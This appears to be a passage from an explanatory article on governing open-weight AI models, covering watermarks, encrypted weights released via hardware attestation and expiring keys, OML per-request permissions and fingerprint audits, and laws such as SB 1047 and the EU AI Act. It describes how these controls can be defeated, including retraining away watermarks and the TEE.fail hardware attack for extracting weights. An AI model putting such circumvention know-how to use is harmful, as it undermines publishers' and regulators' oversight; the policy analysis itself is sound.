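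With open weights, the main difficulty is that the model server's code performs the second step, so the operator can turn it off. A publisher can instead put the pattern into the weights by training the model to imitate watermarked text. Tse and colleagues warn that further training or editing can remove this kind of watermark too. The watermark would therefore mostly identify text from people who hadn't tried to hide its source. That could include strangers on open servers, since they often use whatever model they find there.

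### Encrypted weights and verified hardware

A publisher can regain much more control by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved machines. Anyone could still copy the encrypted file, but it would be useless without the key.

The arrangement relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It could work like this:

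1. The operator downloads the encrypted weights and starts a model server that the publisher has approved. The processor loads it into protected memory and calculates a digital fingerprint of the program.
2. The publisher's key server sends a random number. The processor returns a report that contains this number, the program's fingerprint and a new public key created inside the protected memory. It signs the report with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation, and the random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
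3. The key server checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the program is an approved version and that the operator's account is in good standing.
4. The key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only the program in the protected memory can read it. The program then decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests.
5. The key comes with an expiry time, say 24 hours. Before then, the program has to repeat the check. If the key server refuses, the program erases the key and the weights from memory.

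The program also needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, or the key would never expire.

Suppose a server renews a 24-hour key at 9:00 and the publisher cancels the account at noon. The server could keep running for another 21 hours. A one-hour key would stop it by 13:00, but a key-server outage of more than an hour would then shut down every honest operator too.

The same arrangement could restore the other controls:

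| Control | How it works | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The key server identifies the operator, and the approved program rejects callers without a credential | Anonymous use and free choice of software |
| Metering and limits | The program counts tokens and reports the total at each renewal | Use that nobody else records |
| Abuse detection | The program runs a guard model on every request | The ability to switch the guard off |
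| Shut-off | The key server refuses to renew the key | Offline use and a permanent copy |

An operator couldn't accidentally turn such a machine into an open server, because the approved program would require a credential on every address it listened on. The prompts could also stay on the operator's machine. But the weights would no longer be open in any useful sense. Researchers couldn't inspect them, firms couldn't freely retrain them, and people with ordinary gaming cards probably couldn't run them, because those cards lack the necessary protection.

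The hardware isn't completely secure either. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access, which an operator misusing a model on their own machine has. A single success could be enough, because the attacker could publish the decrypted weights for anyone to run without a key.

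Tse and colleagues consider encryption of this kind promising but note that nobody has demonstrated it for the largest models.

### Permission for each request

*OML* proposes even finer control, in which a model works properly only if its owner has approved the particular request. The user sends the owner a code calculated from the prompt, and the owner returns a permission that fits only that prompt:

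```
permission = sign(code(prompt), owner's secret key)
```

The model answers poorly unless the permission is valid. The owner can therefore charge for every request and stop serving a user immediately, which would restore metering and a kill switch. Abuse detection would be harder to restore, because the owner can't judge whether a request is harmful if the code hides the prompt, as Cheng and colleagues intend.

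The check is hard to protect from removal, because anyone with the file could delete it if it were an ordinary instruction in the program. Cheng and colleagues want to build the check into the model's calculations, so that removing it would ruin the model. They also prove that no version can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved requests, because that person could use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

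The most secure version keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs, but the model then runs 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that now takes ten seconds would take from almost three hours to almost twelve days.

The version that the researchers built, OML 1.0, is much less ambitious. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every request. Inspectors secretly send fingerprint questions to the companies' public services. If a company gives the matching reply but has no record of permission, it loses money from its deposit. The chance of catching a company that leaves a share *a* of its requests unreported, using *n* questions, is:

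```
1 − (1 − a)^n
```

A company that left 10% of requests unreported would be caught 99.5% of the time with 50 questions. If later training had destroyed half of the fingerprints, the chance would still be about 93%. This could work well for businesses that sell access to a model. It does not help against an operator who never signs the licence and misuses the model on a closed server.

### What the law requires

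California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training such a model. Critics feared that this would effectively ban open weights, since no publisher could shut down other people's copies. The final text limited the requirement to training and to models, including modified versions, that the developer controlled.

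A publisher could therefore have met the shutdown duty while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere. It would still have had to take reasonable care that the model, even if modified, didn't help cause a catastrophe, and that duty might have made it hesitate to release the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

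The European Union's AI Act exempts publishers who release weights under a genuinely free licence from some of the technical documentation that others must prepare, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The publisher then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft does little once the weights are public.

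The European Commission can order a publisher to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could stop official downloads and pressure companies that host the model in Europe, but it wouldn't delete private copies.

Most models on exposed servers are also far too small for the stricter rules to apply. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^23 calculations. That is 7% of the European threshold and less than 1% of the Californian one.

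The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party is mainly about dependence on Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee notes that people can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, which makes it harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The recommendations described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A component list would help a company find the models it runs, but a ban on buying Chinese models wouldn't switch off existing copies.

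China may become more restrictive too. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see the government moving towards allowing free release of basic models, requiring security reviews for the most advanced, and restricting the most sensitive to domestic use. The reviews would take place before publication, when a government can still prevent a release.

### Staged release and its costs

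Staged release gives a publisher time to find problems while it still controls the model. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security companies tested the model first, then Z.AI opened it to more people through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the delay, defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the model. The publisher can also withhold the weights if the tests go badly.

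The delay doesn't make the published file any safer. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. This was probably GLM-5.3. An American developer had judged the model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that assessment is right, the staged release gave defenders some time, but attackers then got nearly the same capability with safeguards they could remove.

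The argument against restrictions is that they mostly burden honest people. When Meta limited access to LLaMA, researchers who followed the rules had to apply and wait, while others took the leaked copy. Encrypted weights would be an even greater burden for a clinic with an unreliable connection or a university that can't afford approved processors, while a criminal could use an older or stolen model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access mainly moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It proposes putting controls in the hardware instead, and guarding against political abuse with measures such as public logs, outside audits and powers that expire unless renewed.

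That argument is strongest for models no better than those already available. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend lighter measures for models well behind the frontier and the most thorough testing for any that surpass the best closed ones. A delay of a few months is a small burden when a model would give attackers new capabilities. Delaying another 8-billion-parameter model would inconvenience ordinary users, while strangers kept using the ones already installed on open servers.
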